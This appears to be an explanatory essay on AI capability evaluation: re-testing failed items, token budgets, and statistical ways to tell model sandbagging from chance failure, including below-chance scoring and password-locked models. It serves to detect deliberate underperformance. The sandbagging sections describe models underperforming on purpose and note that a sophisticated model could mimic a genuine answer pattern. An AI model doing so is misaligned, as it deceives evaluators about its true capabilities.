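An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's abilities has good reason to count every genuine success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists generating several answers and choosing the best among its elicitation techniques. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in deployment. METR had a similar aim in its 2024 guidelines. If people misusing a model can try again, the risk is about the same whether a better prompt or a second attempt produced the success.

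Regression to the mean makes a large difference to a claim about the prompt. In the earlier control example, the evaluator can report that the model solved 112 of 200 items within two attempts, but can credit the new prompt with only seven of the 22 recoveries.

Even a merged score that counts every success isn't an upper bound on what the model can do, because some items that failed twice would pass on a later attempt. An evaluator would need to see about 150 failures in a row on a single item to rule out a success probability of 0.02 or more with 95% confidence. A merged score tends to overstate how well a model does in one attempt and understate how well it does in many.

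#### Larger token budgets

Letting a model do more work can produce a real gain. Staff at METR argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), a post on the joelbkr blog, that many benchmarks understate models' performance because they don't allow enough work. They recommend letting a model spend tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than a person would.

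PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model by further training. Some agents stopped after two to four hours on average, and longer runs tended to score higher. Extra time could explain the higher scores, but agents may also work longer when a run is going well. Randomly assigning some runs to continue would separate the two explanations.

The METR staff's main example is RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which scores kept rising as METR collected more samples. In a footnote, they explain that a single attempt usually levels off over time. A scaffold could produce the continued rise by making many short, independent attempts and keeping the best, since agents can usually see their scores as they work. The gain is real for anyone who can use such a scaffold, but it comes from repetition and a reliable way to choose, so it is not evidence that longer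 attempts are better.

To test whether a longer attempt helps, an evaluator should compare it with several fresh, shorter attempts that use the same total number of tokens, and choose the final answer the same way for both. Suppose a model passes 30% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 60% with 10 million. Five short attempts use as many tokens as one long one. If every task has a 30% chance of being solved in a short attempt, the five attempts would solve 83% of tasks at least once, more than the long attempt. If half the tasks have a 60% chance and the rest are impossible at the smaller budget, the five attempts would solve only 49%, fewer than the long attempt.

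McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of larger token budgets without re-testing failures. They gave each attempt a large budget and recorded when it first produced a correct answer, then used the same attempts to calculate the score at smaller budgets. A correct answer that first appears after 4 million tokens counts as a failure at 1 million and a success at 10 million. The extra successes come from letting the same attempt continue, so regression to the mean can't explain them.

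Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, but the test used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

A further analysis of the same attempts compared long and short ones at equal total budgets. Splitting the budget across several short attempts worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and the medical benchmark HealthBench, where the model answers questions without tools. It worked least well on tasks where the agent builds on its earlier work in a software environment, because each new attempt has to start that work again.

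How much of a gain carries over to real use also depends on the scoring. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even when the model received no feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. Someone without an answer key might not know which submission to use, though a small pilot suggested that a language model could often choose well on some benchmarks.

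### Whether the model was withholding effort

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model can fail an item and then pass it with a new prompt without having sandbagged the first time. If it has a 0.5 probability of passing the item on each run, it will fail and then pass in a quarter of all pairs of runs.

A failure followed by a success on the same item is only weak evidence of sandbagging. Suppose a sandbagging model would pass an item 2% of the time with the old prompt and 90% with the new one. It would fail and then pass 88% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that has a 50% chance of passing with either prompt. This result therefore multiplies the odds of sandbagging by about 3.5. If the probability of sandbagging was 1% beforehand, it rises to only about 3%.

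A model can also fail a task it is able to do for many ordinary reasons. It may fail by chance, or because it lacked something the task requires, such as enough tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's shorter cybersecurity tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens. A model that failed one of these tasks on a smaller budget may only have needed more tokens.

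Repeated runs make the explanations easier to tell apart. The table gives possible results for ten runs of one item with each prompt.

| Old prompt | New prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 passes | 6 passes | Variation between runs |
| 0 passes | 9 passes, with advice about the task | The advice raised p, perhaps by supplying something the model lacked |
| 0 passes | 9 passes, with an added phrase that gives no help | The model could already do the task, but something about the old prompt prevented it |

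The last pattern is the strongest evidence of sandbagging, but the old prompt might also have triggered a refusal or a formatting error. Reading the failed transcripts can help rule these out. The evaluator should also try other irrelevant phrases, since any change in wording might have had the same effect.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) sets a similar standard for models that researchers had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one evaluation task. The difference had to be repeatable and significant on McNemar's test with 100 samples, and the password could not give any help with the task.

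The significance test matters because a 10-point difference can easily arise by chance. If 15 of 100 items change from fail to pass and five change from pass to fail, the p-value is 0.04. But if the model has a 50% chance of passing each item, about 50 items will change outcome between two runs. A split of 30 gains and 20 losses is also a 10-point difference, but its p-value is 0.20. Repeating the comparison also guards against picking one lucky result from many evaluation tasks.

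#### Scores below chance

Psychologists have long used a different test for people who may be faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score near chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a score significantly below chance suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 and would score 12 or less well under 1% of the time.

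This test is valid for results from the full question set or from new runs of the failed questions, but not for the failed questions' first-run results. Those are always 0% because the evaluator selected questions the model got wrong, so any model would seem to be avoiding the right answers.

A score near chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the first study, had chosen option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions, this behaviour produces a score near chance. An unusual concentration of answers could be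 a warning sign, but the follow-up notes that a sufficiently sophisticated model might imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a model that was trying.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes tests that use a series of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. The tests are based on a simple theoretical model of an agent's behaviour, so they may not work on real systems.

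In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. *Below-Chance Blindness*, however, cites a 2024 study that reported some models underperforming spontaneously. Whichever is right, an evaluator who sees only a failure followed by a pass should consider ordinary variation first.

### When a control finds no difference

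A small control study can also lead an evaluator to dismiss a method that works, if they treat a non-significant result as proof that it doesn't. In the 200-item control example, the new method has a real effect, but McNemar's test would detect it only about three times in ten with one run per method. With five runs per method, it would detect the effect about nine times in ten.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value alone. Jain and Vedam's interval for their restart method was wide enough to include a substantial benefit. *Repair or Resample?* reports a narrower interval for Magentic-One, one of its three multi-agent frameworks. When the agents were asked to reflect on their failed answer, the recovery rate was 2.8 points lower than with a plain re-run (95% interval for the difference: −7.7 to 2.2). This difference was not significant either, but the interval makes a gain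 of more than about two points unlikely.

To conclude that a method isn't worth using, an evaluator should decide in advance the smallest gain that would matter. If the whole interval for the gain falls below that figure, the study supports dropping the method. If the interval includes larger gains, the evaluator needs more items or runs to decide.
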